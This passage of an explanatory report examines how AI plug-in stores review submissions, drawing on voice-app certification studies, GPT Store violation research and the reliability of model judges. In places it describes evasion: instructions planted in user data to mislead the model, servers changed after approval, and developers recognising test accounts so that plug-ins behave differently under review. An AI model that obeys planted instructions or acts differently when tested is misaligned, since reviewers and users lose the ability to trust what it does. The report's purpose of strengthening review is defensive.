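Anthropic vets plugin packages more closely. It takes them from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, and checks that the submitter has permission to change the code there. It then runs a security scan on the exact version submitted, which can pass, fail or be held for a human reviewer. A failure notice may give the category of problem, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination. By default, an Anthropic reviewer publishes each version that passes, but may not have read every file. An organisation can create at most ten submissions in 24 hours, which slows down anyone trying to find the scanner's limits by trial and error.

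The code must also be public by the time the plugin goes live, which Apple and Google don't require of phone apps. Independent researchers and competitors can then look for problems the store has missed. They can only inspect the package, though, and if it connects to a remote server, the server's code can stay private.

The two AI companies therefore focus on different kinds of submission. OpenAI asks for test cases when a plug-in has a server and relies on scanning when it doesn't. Anthropic by default involves a person in publishing packages it can read in full, but lists most servers after an automatic scan. Each company also makes its own decision. OpenAI tells developers that approval in Claude's marketplace does not transfer to its own, so Acme has to go through review again even if it submits the same files.

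### Microsoft and Dify

Microsoft's Agent Store offers agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. It opened in May 2025 with more than 70 agents (Microsoft, 2025) and includes agents from Microsoft, its partners and the customer's own organisation. An agent can be as simple as a version of Copilot with its own instructions and sources of information.

Microsoft reused some of its existing stores and review rules for business software. *Validation guidelines for Copilot agents* applies the rules on names and screenshots from the store for Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and adds Copilot-specific requirements, such as at least one screenshot of the agent working in Copilot. Microsoft says it checks the e-mail address, employment and business of publishers who enrol in Partner Center, its portal for outside companies. The employment check guards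 against people who use the name of a real company they don't work for.

Microsoft also checks an agent's manifest against its responsible AI rules when the developer publishes the agent, and runs the same kind of check when someone installs the agent directly instead of through the store. Microsoft runs further checks when Copilot processes a user's request. At that point the software can examine the actual words of the request, which a reviewer could not have seen beforehand.

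Employers review the agents that their employees build in-house. According to Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder*, an administrator has to approve each agent, and each update, before colleagues can find it in the store. An administrator may know much better than Microsoft whether an agent should have access to the payroll, but may not be able to recognise a malicious instruction. That ability will vary a good deal between a bank and a small office.

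Dify, a platform for building AI applications, runs a marketplace closer to the traditional software model. Developers submit each complete plug-in package in a separate public request on GitHub for automated and human review. The source code, contact details, privacy policy and statement of risks must all describe the same plug-in. Dify also provides a tool that looks up known vulnerabilities in the outside software a package uses. Dify's reviewers can inspect more of a plug-in than OpenAI's reviewers can of Acme's server, although a Dify package may also call remote services.

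### Adding a server without review

Developers can also reach users outside the stores by publishing a server's address on a website or in an open registry that lists servers with little or no prior review. A Claude user who has the address can add the server as a "Custom" connector. Anthropic has not reviewed these connectors, which use the same technology as those in its directory. If Anthropic refuses to list Acme's server, users won't find it in the directory, but anyone who has the address can still add it.

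OpenAI also lets workspace administrators import a catalogue of plug-ins from GitHub and synchronise it daily. It holds plug-ins in its public directory to a higher standard than those installed only in a workspace. This resembles Apple's arrangement for the Mac more than its traditional one for the iPhone.

The table compares these routes for a phone app and for a plug-in with a remote server. Its last column describes a server that a Claude user found in an open registry and added by its address. Any checks the registry makes would be in addition to those listed.

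| | Apple | Google Play | OpenAI | Anthropic, Community | Server added by address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registered developer, fee and signing certificate | Verified developer and fee | Verified person or business, plus proof of control of the domain | Paid account, company details and contact | No check by Anthropic |
| Code inspection | Malware scan of the app | Automated screening of the app | Scan of skills and tool definitions, not of server code | Scan of the submission, not of server code | None by Anthropic |
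| Behavioral testing | Software runs the app and a reviewer tries it | Crash tests before review; later tests not described in detail | Eight trial requests written by the developer | Developer confirms having run every tool | Left to the user |
| Human review | Every app and update | Submissions that software flags | A review team, with no promise to see every plug-in | Some submissions | None by Anthropic |
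| What the store keeps | The app package | The app package | The ZIP and approved tool definitions | The listing; the developer controls the tools | No reviewed copy |

OpenAI closely follows app review when it checks identities, requires a working demo account, compares the listing with the product, gives warnings before submission, and lets developers choose the publication date. These steps carry over well because they don't depend on where the program runs. For example, a reviewer needs a working login whether the product is an app or runs in ChatGPT.

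Other steps have no real equivalent in a phone store. One is checking how tool definitions affect the model. Another is trying requests that the product should refuse, because users can ask an assistant for anything, while an app usually has no button for something it can't do. Apple and Google don't require developers to supply such requests.

Apple runs an app's code under observation during review, but OpenAI and Anthropic cannot do this with a remote server's code.

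## An earlier attempt: certifying third-party apps for Alexa and Google Assistant

Several years before the first ChatGPT plugins, Amazon and Google were vetting apps that outside developers made for their voice assistants, Alexa and Google Assistant. Amazon called these apps skills and Google called them actions. Both companies borrowed public listings, written rules and pre-publication review from the phone stores, and they called the review certification. But a voice app's code ran on a server, often one the developer controlled, and reviewers mostly had to judge the app by talking to it.

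### The interaction model and the back end

Suppose Acme had built an Alexa skill in 2020 that let people search their notes by voice. Amazon would have held one part, the interaction model. This contained the phrase that opened the skill, a list of intents (things a user could ask for, such as finding notes), sample sentences for each intent, and slots (blanks in those sentences for details such as a topic). The other part, the back end, would have been Acme's own program, which determined Alexa's replies.

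*Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (Seymour, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alexa handles a request to a voice app. The speaker in the user's home streams the audio to Amazon, whose software transcribes it, picks a voice app and an intent, and calls the developer's code. The code returns a reply, which Amazon turns into speech. None of the app's code runs on the user's device, so reviewers have no package to inspect.

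Amazon locked a skill's interaction model after approval. According to its *Submit Alexa Skills for Certification*, developers can't change a live skill's configuration and must work on a separate development version. To add a new kind of request, Acme had to go through certification again. Amazon made an exception for small changes, such as new film titles in a cinema skill, and its *Update Live Skills in Minutes* (2020) announced an automatic check for them. Acme could change its back end at any time without another review. OpenAI now makes a similar distinction between the tool definitions it stores and the developer's live server.

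The interaction model limited what the back end could collect to some extent. Alexa passed on a user's words only if they matched something the developer had registered, so a skill designed to accept film titles couldn't easily start collecting addresses. But developers could define very broad slots, and Google offered a ready-made type that accepted anything a user said. Google removed that type after researchers reported the risk.

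In *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2022) explain why even an honest voice app was hard to test. The reviewer had a list of intents but didn't know what order to try them in. A request for a taxi, for example, might work only after the user had given an address. The reviewer had to find these sequences by talking to the app and could easily miss some. They propose that developers submit a map of the conversation, which testers could follow and the platform could enforce. They also suggest that Amazon and Google run the code themselves so that the companies would know when it changed, although a voice app could still fetch new content from elsewhere.

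### An experiment with 615 submissions

Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, tested certification by submitting 234 Alexa skills and 381 Google actions between April 2019 and July 2020. Each was designed to break one of 55 content or privacy policies, and five security researchers confirmed the violations. Many of the apps were very simple. Some gave a single fact and stopped, while others were stories that asked for personal information in their opening sentence, where a tester could hardly miss it.

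| | Alexa skills certified | Google actions certified |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 234 of 234 (100%) | 148 of 381 (39%) |
| General | 115 of 115 (100%) | 104 of 201 (52%) |
| For children | 119 of 119 (100%) | 44 of 180 (24%) |
| *Selected violations* | | |
| Children's app collects personal information | 7 of 7 | 5 of 25 |
| Children's app has content unsuitable for all ages | 5 of 5 | 0 of 24 |
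| General app collects health information | 2 of 2 | 0 of 10 |
| General app makes false or misleading medical claims | 3 of 3 | 10 of 11 |

Amazon approved 193 of the Alexa skills, or 82 per cent, on their first submission. The researchers revised the other 41 to make the violations harder to find. Amazon certified 38 of them on the second submission and the last three after further submissions. The researchers tried the same approach with Google, but 233 actions never passed.

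Both companies' testers normally heard fewer than three replies from each voice app. Amazon also missed violations that its testers had evidently encountered. It certified a children's skill that asked for the user's full name, even though the researchers' database showed that someone or something at Amazon had entered one during testing. The researchers also submitted 20 skills, each with a different violation, from a single account within ten minutes, and Amazon approved them all that day.

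An experiment like this could harm users and reviewers, and the researchers obtained approval from their university's ethics board. For the riskier kinds of content, the voice app first gave a spoken warning and told the listener how to stop. After certification, the researchers removed the violation but left the harmless version in the store for a few days to check its usage figures. They deleted any personal data they had collected. Some users enabled the skills, but the figures showed that none of them had encountered the violations.

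Amazon told the researchers that it had added further certification checks. Google promised continued improvements and paid the researchers a reward for reporting flaws. The percentages therefore apply to certification in 2019 and 2020, before the companies responded to the findings.

### Why Google did better

The architecture was much the same at both companies, so it can't explain the gap between 100 and 39 per cent. Reviewers could catch a violation in a voice app's first sentence without seeing the code, by listening and applying the rules. Google's reviewers evidently did this more often.

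Google also set requirements that didn't depend on seeing the code. Every action needed a privacy policy and a name that didn't sound like another action's, and a developer account could have only 12 projects unless Google agreed to more. Amazon allowed unlimited skills and duplicate names, and ran programmes that rewarded developers for building more of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Amazon put the number of skills ahead of their quality. That would explain the results, but they had no inside evidence of Amazon's motives.

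The two percentages are not exact error rates. Google rejected some actions because the spoken warning made them look like unfinished tests, so it didn't necessarily notice the violation, which would make its review look better than it was. On the other hand, the researchers based their list of policies on Amazon's, and several rules applied only to Alexa. For example, Google certified all five actions that recommended other developers' voice apps, but the study lists the rule against this as Amazon's alone. A few rules applied only to Google, which complicates Amazon's score too. But the rules on children's personal information and unsuitable content applied to both companies, and the gap between them is even wider on those, although Amazon's samples are small.

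Google also enforced some rules much better than others. It rejected all ten general actions that collected health information but approved ten of the eleven that made false or misleading medical claims. Reviewers can recognise a question about somebody's health without special knowledge, but they may need medical training, or at least time to look things up, to spot a false claim about a drug.

Amazon hosted the code for 203 of the 234 Alexa skills in the experiment. It prevented developers from editing this code during review and unlocked it after certification. It still approved all 203 skills. Hosting the code helps a store only if its reviewers are allowed to examine it and do so. The researchers recommended that Amazon and Google get developers' permission to examine their code.

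The researchers also published a children's Alexa skill that asked only for a first name during certification, then changed the question on the back end and, in their own test, collected a full name. Reviewers could not have found the new question by testing the conversation more carefully, because the skill didn't ask it yet. Amazon could, however, have noticed that the interaction model already had a slot broad enough to collect several kinds of personal information. The researchers concluded that developers could change Google actions in the same way, so Google's stricter certification left this gap open too.

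### What researchers found in the stores

Cheng and colleagues also looked for violations in voice apps that other developers had published. They manually tested 755 of the 3,401 children's skills in the Alexa store. They used software to search the skills' replies for likely violations, then checked the results themselves. They found 31 skills that broke the rules: 18 asked for information such as a name or age, nine contained advertising or sent children to outside content, and four asked for a good rating. Another 34 skills did not work. They also tested all 114 actions in Google's children's section and found one violation.

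The 31 skills are about 4 per cent of those tested. The rate among all children's skills was probably lower, because the researchers had picked skills that had a privacy policy, and so might collect data, or had poor ratings. They also didn't measure how many violations their method missed.

In a broader study, Christopher Lentzsch and colleagues collected 90,194 Alexa skills from seven national stores. NC State's *Study Reveals Extent of Privacy Vulnerabilities With Amazon's Alexa* (2021), a university press release, summarises the findings. Amazon didn't verify developers' names, so anyone could publish a skill under a trusted company's name. Among 1,146 skills that requested sensitive data, 23.3 per cent had no privacy policy or one that was misleading or incomplete. After one of the team's own skills was approved, the team changed it to request more information from users.

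Threatpost (2021) also reports that only 36,055 of the skills had an opening phrase that no other skill used. A user could therefore ask for one skill and get another. The researchers found no substantial abuse of confusing names, even though Amazon had left it possible.

Amazon rejected the criticism. It told Threatpost that it reviewed security during certification and continually monitored live skills, and that any offending skills it identified were "blocked during certification or quickly deactivated". If so, monitoring might have made up for some of the weaknesses in certification.

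Edu and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Alexa skill privacy practices across three years*, provide a partial test of this reply. They reported 675 skills with privacy problems to Amazon and the developers. Of the 246 whose privacy policies did not properly match their use of data, 107 still had the problem almost a year later. Seymour, Coté and Such describe a worse case, a skill called "Praise Me" that asked users for personal data and linked to a pornographic site instead of a privacy policy. It was still doing so more than two years after researchers reported it.

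Amazon's monitoring may have been better at finding openly malicious behavior than bad privacy policies. But these skills didn't need detecting, because researchers had already supplied their names. Edu and colleagues found, however, that privacy practices in the store improved over the three years as a whole.

Counts like these may overstate the danger to users because they treat unused skills the same as popular ones. Most Alexa skills were rarely used, and some developers believed that Amazon checked popular ones more carefully.

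Users expected a lot from certification. In a survey of 203 people by Cheng and colleagues, 71 per cent of Alexa users and 90 per cent of Google Assistant users definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. More than 90 per cent of each group wanted bad voice apps rejected before publication. About 42 per cent of the Alexa users enabled skills by voice, so they didn't see the store's description or privacy information first.

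### Certification from the developer's side

Seymour, Abdi and colleagues interviewed 30 developers of voice apps, half of them professionals, and analysed 27 of the interviews. The developers generally found that ordinary functions passed easily, but they described certification overall as arbitrary and inconsistent, especially for anything unusual. One said that Amazon had rejected a feature after approving it for two years, and asked, "why have you allowed it through certification like 20 times?" Another submitted a skill in several countries. The French team objected to one feature and the Mexican team to another, while the remaining teams accepted both.

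Some apps were rejected because of the state of their back end during testing. One developer's Alexa skill for booking shared resources could fail review if everything was already booked when the reviewer tried it, even though the skill was working correctly. Acme would face the same risk if somebody emptied its test account just before a review.

Unlike most hobbyists, most of the professional Alexa developers had contacts inside Amazon who could speed up certification or give them access to extra functions. Certification could take anywhere from a day or two to two weeks, so developers tried to avoid it by designing updates that changed only the back end, which needed no approval. Most of them were trying to fix or improve a legitimate product, so the slow and unpredictable reviews encouraged honest developers to put more of their work where Amazon couldn't check it.

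The interviews can't show how common these experiences were. The researchers found participants through the stores and a London developer network, and the professionals gave the fullest accounts. But the complaints fit the results of the earlier experiment, in which Amazon and Google sometimes gave different verdicts on the same voice app.

### What has happened since

Google announced in June 2022 that it would end its third-party voice apps, and removed them all on 13 June 2023, according to Google's *Conversational Actions sunset overview*. 9to5Google reported that Google blamed a lack of use. Nothing in the announcement suggests that certification failures played a part.

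*Google Assistant Actions (Voice Apps) to Sunset, Focus Shifts to Android Apps* (2022) explains that Google wanted developers to add voice commands to their Android apps instead of building voice apps. These commands operate an app from Google Play, so Google has the app's package to review. It often had no package to review for voice apps.

Amazon kept the original Alexa store open but has turned its attention to Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on large language models. Lowpass' *Amazon's Alexa+ plans worry voice developers*, published in March 2025, put the number of original skills at 160,000. Amazon said it would support the vast majority of those that customers used. It had ended its main reward programme for developers on 1 July 2024, according to Amazon's *Deprecated Features*.

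Developers can now extend Alexa+ with "add-ons", some of which connect to MCP servers. Amazon is far more selective this time. Its *Build for Alexa+* says the building tools are available only to select partners, and Amazon assigns each one a technical adviser who helps with testing and certification. This makes closer checking practical, but a store that accepts plug-ins from any verified developer can't work with each of them this way.

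Amazon has also extended its certification standards to live add-ons. According to its *Certify and Publish Your MCP Add-ons*, Amazon will suppress an add-on if its server falls below the standards, until the server meets them again. In more serious cases, the developer has to repeat certification. In July 2026, Amazon still described its criteria as preliminary and didn't explain how it would detect that a server had got worse.

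### How far the comparison holds

Voice apps were in some ways easier to review than today's plug-ins. Their developers mostly wrote the replies in advance, so a reviewer who repeated a conversation could usually expect the same answer. With Acme Notes, the model may choose a different tool or word its answer differently the next time. A typical voice app also had access to less information. It received what the user said and could request certain account details, while an assistant with Acme Notes installed may also be able to read the user's e-mail. If certification struggled with voice apps, plug-in reviewers have a harder task, and their mistakes could do more harm.

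Plug-in stores can avoid some of Amazon's mistakes more easily. OpenAI already verifies the identity of every publisher, which prevents the simple impersonation that Lentzsch and colleagues found. Alexa also read out the developer's words, including any improper question, whereas ChatGPT normally writes its own answer from what the plug-in's server returns and may leave such a question out. This protects users only partly, because the server's text can also mislead the model.

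Long test conversations are also much easier to run now, because a language model can play the user. In 2020 the VPA Sec Lab, the companion site to the certification experiment, could only propose training a simulated user for this purpose. Automated testing was already possible, though. Cheng and colleagues describe SkillExplorer, a research tool that used hand-written grammar rules to converse with 28,904 Alexa skills and 1,897 Google actions. It found more than 1,000 that asked for personal information in ways the developer rules didn't allow. Amazon and Google had far greater resources than the academics who built the tool, and could have tested more than a few replies.

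## Testing a product whose answers vary

Suppose a reviewer asks Acme Notes for the notes about the launch and gets the right ones. With an ordinary program, another tester who pressed the same button with the same data would usually get the same result. With a plug-in, the next attempt may go differently because a language model chooses the tool, fills in the search terms and writes the answer each time. One successful test is therefore weaker evidence of what users will get.

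### What can change between two tests

The most obvious factor is the user's wording. "Find my notes about the launch" practically contains the search terms, but a user might ask, "What did we tell the printers in March?" The model then has to infer which words to send to search_notes, and it may choose poor ones.

The result also depends on which model the assistant is running, the tool definition, and the user's data. If Acme changes a few words in the description of search_notes, the model may call it more often, or fail to call it when it should. A test account might hold a dozen tidy notes, while a real customer has thousands, including notes about three different launches and perhaps one with a planted instruction. Other installed plug-ins can also interfere. For example, the model may send the request to a second plug-in that searches documents. Models also usually pick their words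 partly at random, so the same request can produce two different answers within a minute.

Phone apps also vary in what they show users, though less than AI plug-ins do. What a shopping app shows depends on the customer's account, country and time of day, and a taxi app that works in London may find no cars in a village. But an app has a limited number of screens and buttons, so a patient reviewer can try most of them, while a plug-in has to handle any sentence a user types.

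Some parts of a plug-in are as predictable as an app. Ordinary code on Acme's server decides whether a user may open a note, so a reviewer can learn a good deal about whether that check works from a few well-chosen attempts to read somebody else's notes, at least until Acme changes the code. The plug-in's summaries vary, so a reviewer can learn much less about the next summary from a few good ones.

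### How many passes are enough

If a plug-in fails in a proportion *p* of uses, and testers run *n* independent trials that are representative of real use, the chance that it passes every trial is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A plug-in that fails one request in ten therefore has a 43 per cent chance of passing all eight trials in a test of eight (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

When a product passes every test, a store needs to estimate the highest failure rate it could plausibly still have. This is usually taken to be the rate *p* at which *n* straight passes would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), called the 95 per cent upper bound. For large *n*, it is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

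| Trials, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | about 31,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the tests can't show that it is. A single failure in 299 trials raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

OpenAI's eight test cases don't support even the 31 per cent figure. Acme chooses them and can replace any that fail, so they aren't the independent, representative sample the formula requires. Only five test whether the plug-in does its job. Even if Acme had drawn those five at random from real users' requests, five passes would only put the bound at 45 per cent. Running the same five cases hundreds of times wouldn't solve the problem, because it would show how results vary by chance but not how they vary with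 wording or data.

Testing on a larger scale forces a store to decide how many failures it will accept. A plug-in that fails once in a thousand uses has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 2,995 trials, so a store that rejected plug-ins for a single failure would reject nearly all plug-ins like it. Setting limits by severity makes more sense. A store might tolerate a missed note in one search out of a hundred, but it should reject a plug-in for a single leak from another customer's account. Serious failures also need trials of their own. If only 20 of the 2,995 trials try to reach another account, the bound for that kind of failure is still 14 per cent.

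### What researchers found in the GPT Store

Researchers have examined far more custom GPTs than this, but they usually tested each one only a few times or not at all. Three studies with data from 2024 looked for violations mainly in what builders had published or written. Su and colleagues looked closely at 1,000 GPTs in 2024, favoring those that could handle files or run code. For *GPTRACKER* (2025), Shen, Shen and colleagues collected listings every two weeks from March to October 2024, had a language model score them, and then had people check the results.

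In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) collected 786,036 AI apps from six stores, including OpenAI's, over five months, but could obtain the builder's instructions for only 57,317 of them. They searched those instructions for harmful content using both a language model and a dictionary of 31,783 suspect words.

A later study, *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025), used software to converse with 782 GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, areas where OpenAI's rules forbid certain services. The software asked directly for forbidden help, without trying to bypass the safeguards, and a second model judged the answers. In January 2026, *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood) found 6,233 medical GPTs and tested 1,500 of them. It also used a model to rate each listing for signs of misuse.

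| Study | Year of data or publication | GPTs examined | What counted as a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 2024 | 1,000 | An openly forbidden service, such as gambling advice or a virtual girlfriend | 0.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | 2024 | 755,297 | A forbidden purpose visible in the name, description or sample prompts | 0.3% |
| Hou and colleagues, GPT Store only | 2024 | 22,961 | Instructions that both detectors flagged as harmful | 3.2% |
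| Rodriguez and colleagues | 2025 | 782 | At least one forbidden answer in a test conversation | 58.7% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 2026 | 1,500 | A listing with a misuse score above 0.45 out of 1 | 49.8% |

The researchers sampled different GPTs and counted different things, so these figures don't show that the store got worse between 2024 and 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues focused on the riskiest subjects and counted a GPT as non-compliant after one bad answer. They wanted to know whether a GPT could break the rules, not how often it did. The two highest figures therefore can't be used as estimates for the whole store.

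The medical figure also depends on how strictly one reads OpenAI's policy. Ogundoyin and colleagues counted health consultations as misuse, though they acknowledged that the policy didn't make clear whether a disclaimer was enough. Shen and colleagues left health advice out of their count because they thought OpenAI's guidance had become too vague. The same symptom checker could therefore count as a violation in one study but not the other. A store's reviewers face the same problem, which more testing won't solve.

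When Rodriguez and colleagues put their questions to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models underneath the GPTs, they found that most of the violations came from the models. Builders' instructions tended to make existing weaknesses worse and seldom created new ones. A reviewer who tests Acme Notes is therefore partly testing ChatGPT. Rejecting GPTs one at a time is an inefficient way to deal with faults in the model, since OpenAI could correct the model once for all of them.

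A builder's instructions can still make a clear difference. Ogundoyin and colleagues asked each of 1,500 medical GPTs the same exam-style diagnostic question five times. Five GPTs refused to give medical advice, and about a quarter of the 1,500 scored 0.8 or less out of 1 for factual quality. Repeating the question captured some of the random variation in answers, but not the effect of a patient describing the same symptoms in different words.

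The researchers also found almost no correlation between factual score and number of conversations among the 1,000 most-used medical GPTs. The store now displays user ratings, which it didn't in March 2024, but 91 per cent of the medical GPTs had none. OpenAI therefore can't rely on users to identify the inaccurate ones.

### Privacy, copyright and outside services

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, checked what GPTs sent to outside services and whether builders disclosed it. Of the 10,000 GPTs they examined, 1,568 used such services, and 738 of these collected users' queries. Collecting queries can be necessary, since a search service can't work without them, although people do put personal details in their questions. It is more worrying that eight GPTs asked for personal data, such as e-mail addresses, that their functions didn't require.

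Wei and colleagues also found 119 pairs of GPTs with nearly identical instructions. In two pairs, different builders had used exactly the same text. This could be a sign of copyright infringement, but similarity alone doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both builders started from a public template.

Privacy policies were often missing or useless. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service*, found that 409 of the 500 most popular GPTs used no outside service. They followed the privacy links for the services the others used, 109 by their count, and could open 92. Some of the remaining links were dead or led only to a company's home page, and one was a placeholder address the builder had never replaced. The problem was worse among less popular GPTs. Ogundoyin and colleagues found a working policy for only 73 of the 170 medical GPTs that could connect to outside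 services.

A store can find dead links automatically with almost no effort, so their presence suggests that OpenAI either didn't check the links or didn't act on the results. It is harder to check whether a policy is accurate. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with the data GPTs could send, covering 5,286 GPTs and 44,102 separate data fields. According to Rodriguez and colleagues' summary, it found that GPTs collected personal data extensively and that builders very often failed to disclose this properly.

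Automated comparisons of this kind can also go wrong. Hou and colleagues concluded that 29 per cent of the outside connections they studied collected more sensitive data than they should. The US National Park Service topped their list, apparently for collecting passport data, among other things. The software may have found only references to the souvenir "passports" in which visitors to American national parks collect stamps.

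OpenAI has changed the models behind custom GPTs since 2024 and is now replacing the GPTs with plug-ins, which face more checks if they have a server. We therefore can't use the old violation rates to estimate how many of today's plug-ins break the rules. The researchers' methods are still useful, and OpenAI could apply them more thoroughly, because it already has the instructions they struggled to get. It also controls the query limits, which allowed Ogundoyin and colleagues only about 100 prompts every three hours. At that speed, 299 trials of one plug-in would take nine hours, and 2,995 would take almost four days.

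### Automated conversations

A store could run thousands of automated conversations with each plug-in, have a model judge them, and send the doubtful ones to human reviewers.

1. A language model writes several thousand requests, based on the listing, the tool definitions and, where privacy rules allow, the kinds of thing users really ask. It varies the wording and includes requests that Acme Notes should decline.
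2. Software runs the requests in each version of the assistant that will offer the plug-in. It uses several test accounts, including an empty one, a crowded one and one with planted instructions, and repeats some conversations with other popular plug-ins installed.
3. The software records which tools the model called and what it sent, as well as the final answer. Simple code can check some results with certainty, for instance whether a note from the wrong workspace appeared.
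4. A different model, the judge, reads each conversation and decides whether it broke a particular rule. It has to quote the passage that supports its decision.
5. People read the conversations where the judge was unsure, where two judges disagreed or where the possible harm was serious. They also read a random sample of the passes.
6. The store repeats the tests when it changes the assistant's model or when the developer changes a tool definition.

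The trials would be much closer to independent and representative than eight cases chosen by Acme, though the test requests would still only imitate real use. Testing on this scale requires Acme's cooperation, because its server would have to handle the traffic. A dishonest developer could still recognise the test accounts, and then no number of trials would reveal how the plug-in treats real users.

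Even a good judge would produce many false alarms, because most conversations would be fine. Suppose the judge catches 95 per cent of bad conversations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good ones. If three conversations in 3,000 are bad, it will probably flag all three, along with about 60 good ones. People could manage to read those 63 or so conversations for one plug-in, but a store that rejected everything its judge flagged would be wrong about most of the flagged conversations.

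Missed violations matter less if they are random. If a judge misses one bad conversation in ten, regardless of kind, the upper bound on the violation rate after 2,995 clean trials rises only from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent. If it always misses the same kind of violation, the danger is much greater, because the trials set no bound on that kind at all. The random sample of passed conversations is meant to catch such blind spots.

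### How well models judge compliance

On narrow questions, models already agree closely with people. Rodriguez and colleagues compared their judge with human labels and reported an F1 score of 0.975. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses violations or raises false alarms. In the medical study, people agreed with the model's verdicts on listings in about 90 per cent of the cases they checked. Most disagreements came from vague descriptions, missing sample prompts or ambiguous phrasing.

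Models do much worse when they have to apply a whole rule book at once. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave ten leading models 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots, and asked them to name every rule that each conversation broke. They tested each conversation with three sets of rules:

| Rules | Average number | Exactly right answers by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
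| Each rule stands alone | 16 | 54.0% |
| Some rules have exceptions or apply only under certain conditions | 29 | 35.3% |
| The same kinds of rule, rewritten with unfamiliar invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall result when partial matches were counted. The scoring in this table is strict, because a conversation broke five to seven rules on average and a model got no credit if it missed one or added one. With the simplest rules, GPT-5.5's lists and the correct lists differed on only about 10 per cent of the rules that appeared in either. A store may also need to know only whether a plug-in broke any rule, not which ones. But most conversations with an honest plug-in break no rules, so the test is little help in estimating how many false alarms a store would get. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

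The kinds of mistake are probably more informative than the scores. With the simple rules, models often reacted to a keyword regardless of who had said it or in what sense. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing something it had only quoted or had even rejected. With exceptions, models often applied the exception because one phrase seemed to trigger it, even though the context ruled it out. Plug-in rules contain many exceptions. For instance, a rule against deleting data might not apply when the user has confirmed the deletion.

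Asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions listed beside it, more than doubled the average score of a smaller model built for such checks, from 24 to 52 per cent. GPT-5.5 gained little on average. It found the exact set of broken rules more often when there were exceptions, in 52 per cent of cases instead of 35, but less often when the rules were simple. This suggests that stores should turn their guidelines into specific yes-or-no questions and test the judge on each one, because no single method works best for every rule.

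More reasoning doesn't always help either. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judged whether users' requests complied with written policies, none of which had been used to train the team's own model. F1 scores ranged from 71 to 89 per cent. The team's own model improved slightly when it reasoned, from 87 to 88 per cent. But one open model scored 87 per cent with little reasoning and 78 per cent with a lot, while its average time per request rose from 8 seconds to 63. At those speeds, it would take about seven hours to judge 2,995 short cases one after another with little reasoning, and more than two days with a lot.

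The choice of judge can also change the result. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested chatbots on questions that involved several of an organisation's policies at once. Strong annotators found the answers hard to judge, and the estimated error rate varied with the model family used as the judge. If a store changed its judge, its measured violation rate might rise or fall even though no plug-in had changed. The store would need to compare the old and new judges on the same human-labelled conversations before using the new one to reject plug-ins.

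Accuracy that is good enough for research may be too low for individual decisions. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) used models to read the privacy policies of about 10,000 Google Play apps so that researchers could compare them with what developers had declared in the store. After checking 100 apps by hand, the researchers considered the models accurate enough for store-wide measurements. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out in a total, but in app review, wrongly approving one app does not make up for wrongly rejecting another.

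### What people should still judge

Software should test a plug-in with twenty phrasings of the same request, because it does this better than human reviewers. Reviewers are more useful when the decision depends on the plug-in's purpose. A GPT that rewrites essays might help a student learn or cheat, and a test conversation could look much the same in both cases. A reviewer can consider the GPT's name, sample prompts, intended audience and advertising elsewhere, and can ask the developer to explain its purpose.

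People also need to judge whether a description is honest, although a model can first compare it with the app's instructions. Hou and colleagues had a small language model do this for 42,892 apps in three stores, and 35 per cent scored below 0.6 out of 1 for consistency. Many of those apps had incomplete or inaccurate descriptions, which could easily be the result of carelessness. But one developer had advertised an app as "the most secure AI source" when its instructions contained code for spreading viruses. A reviewer can ask a careless developer for a better description and reject the app with the virus code. A person should also look at borderline findings of harmful content. The study's two detectors agreed on only about half of the apps that either flagged, and the most frequent suspect words included "love", "fight" and "power".

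Human reviewers also have to supply context that isn't in the conversation. A request for a home address is normal in a delivery plug-in but suspicious in a calculator, and a reviewer who knows that the National Park Service's passports are souvenirs won't conclude that the agency is collecting travel documents. The store may need specialists to review medical or legal plug-ins, since Google's reviewers let through nearly all the false medical claims in the voice-app experiment.

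Finally, people must decide what the rules mean before a model judge can apply them. For example, store staff must decide whether a symptom checker with a disclaimer is acceptable, turn that decision into a question the judge can answer, and revise it when an unexpected case comes up. If reviewers keep overturning the judge's decisions on the same rule, the rule may need rewriting.

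## Changes made after approval

A developer who changes the program itself submits a new package to Apple or Google for review. If Acme rewrites its phone app, users keep the old version until the new one has passed. But Acme can rewrite the server behind Acme Notes the evening after OpenAI approves the plug-in, and users will get the new version with their next request.

Phone apps depend on servers too, so this problem is older than AI plug-ins. Apple has several rules against secretly changing an app after approval, but developers were still evading them in 2026.

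### Apple's rules

Apple's guideline 2.3.1 bans "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". "Dormant" covers a feature that is in the package during review but that the developer switches on later. Apple can expel developers for serious or repeated breaches.

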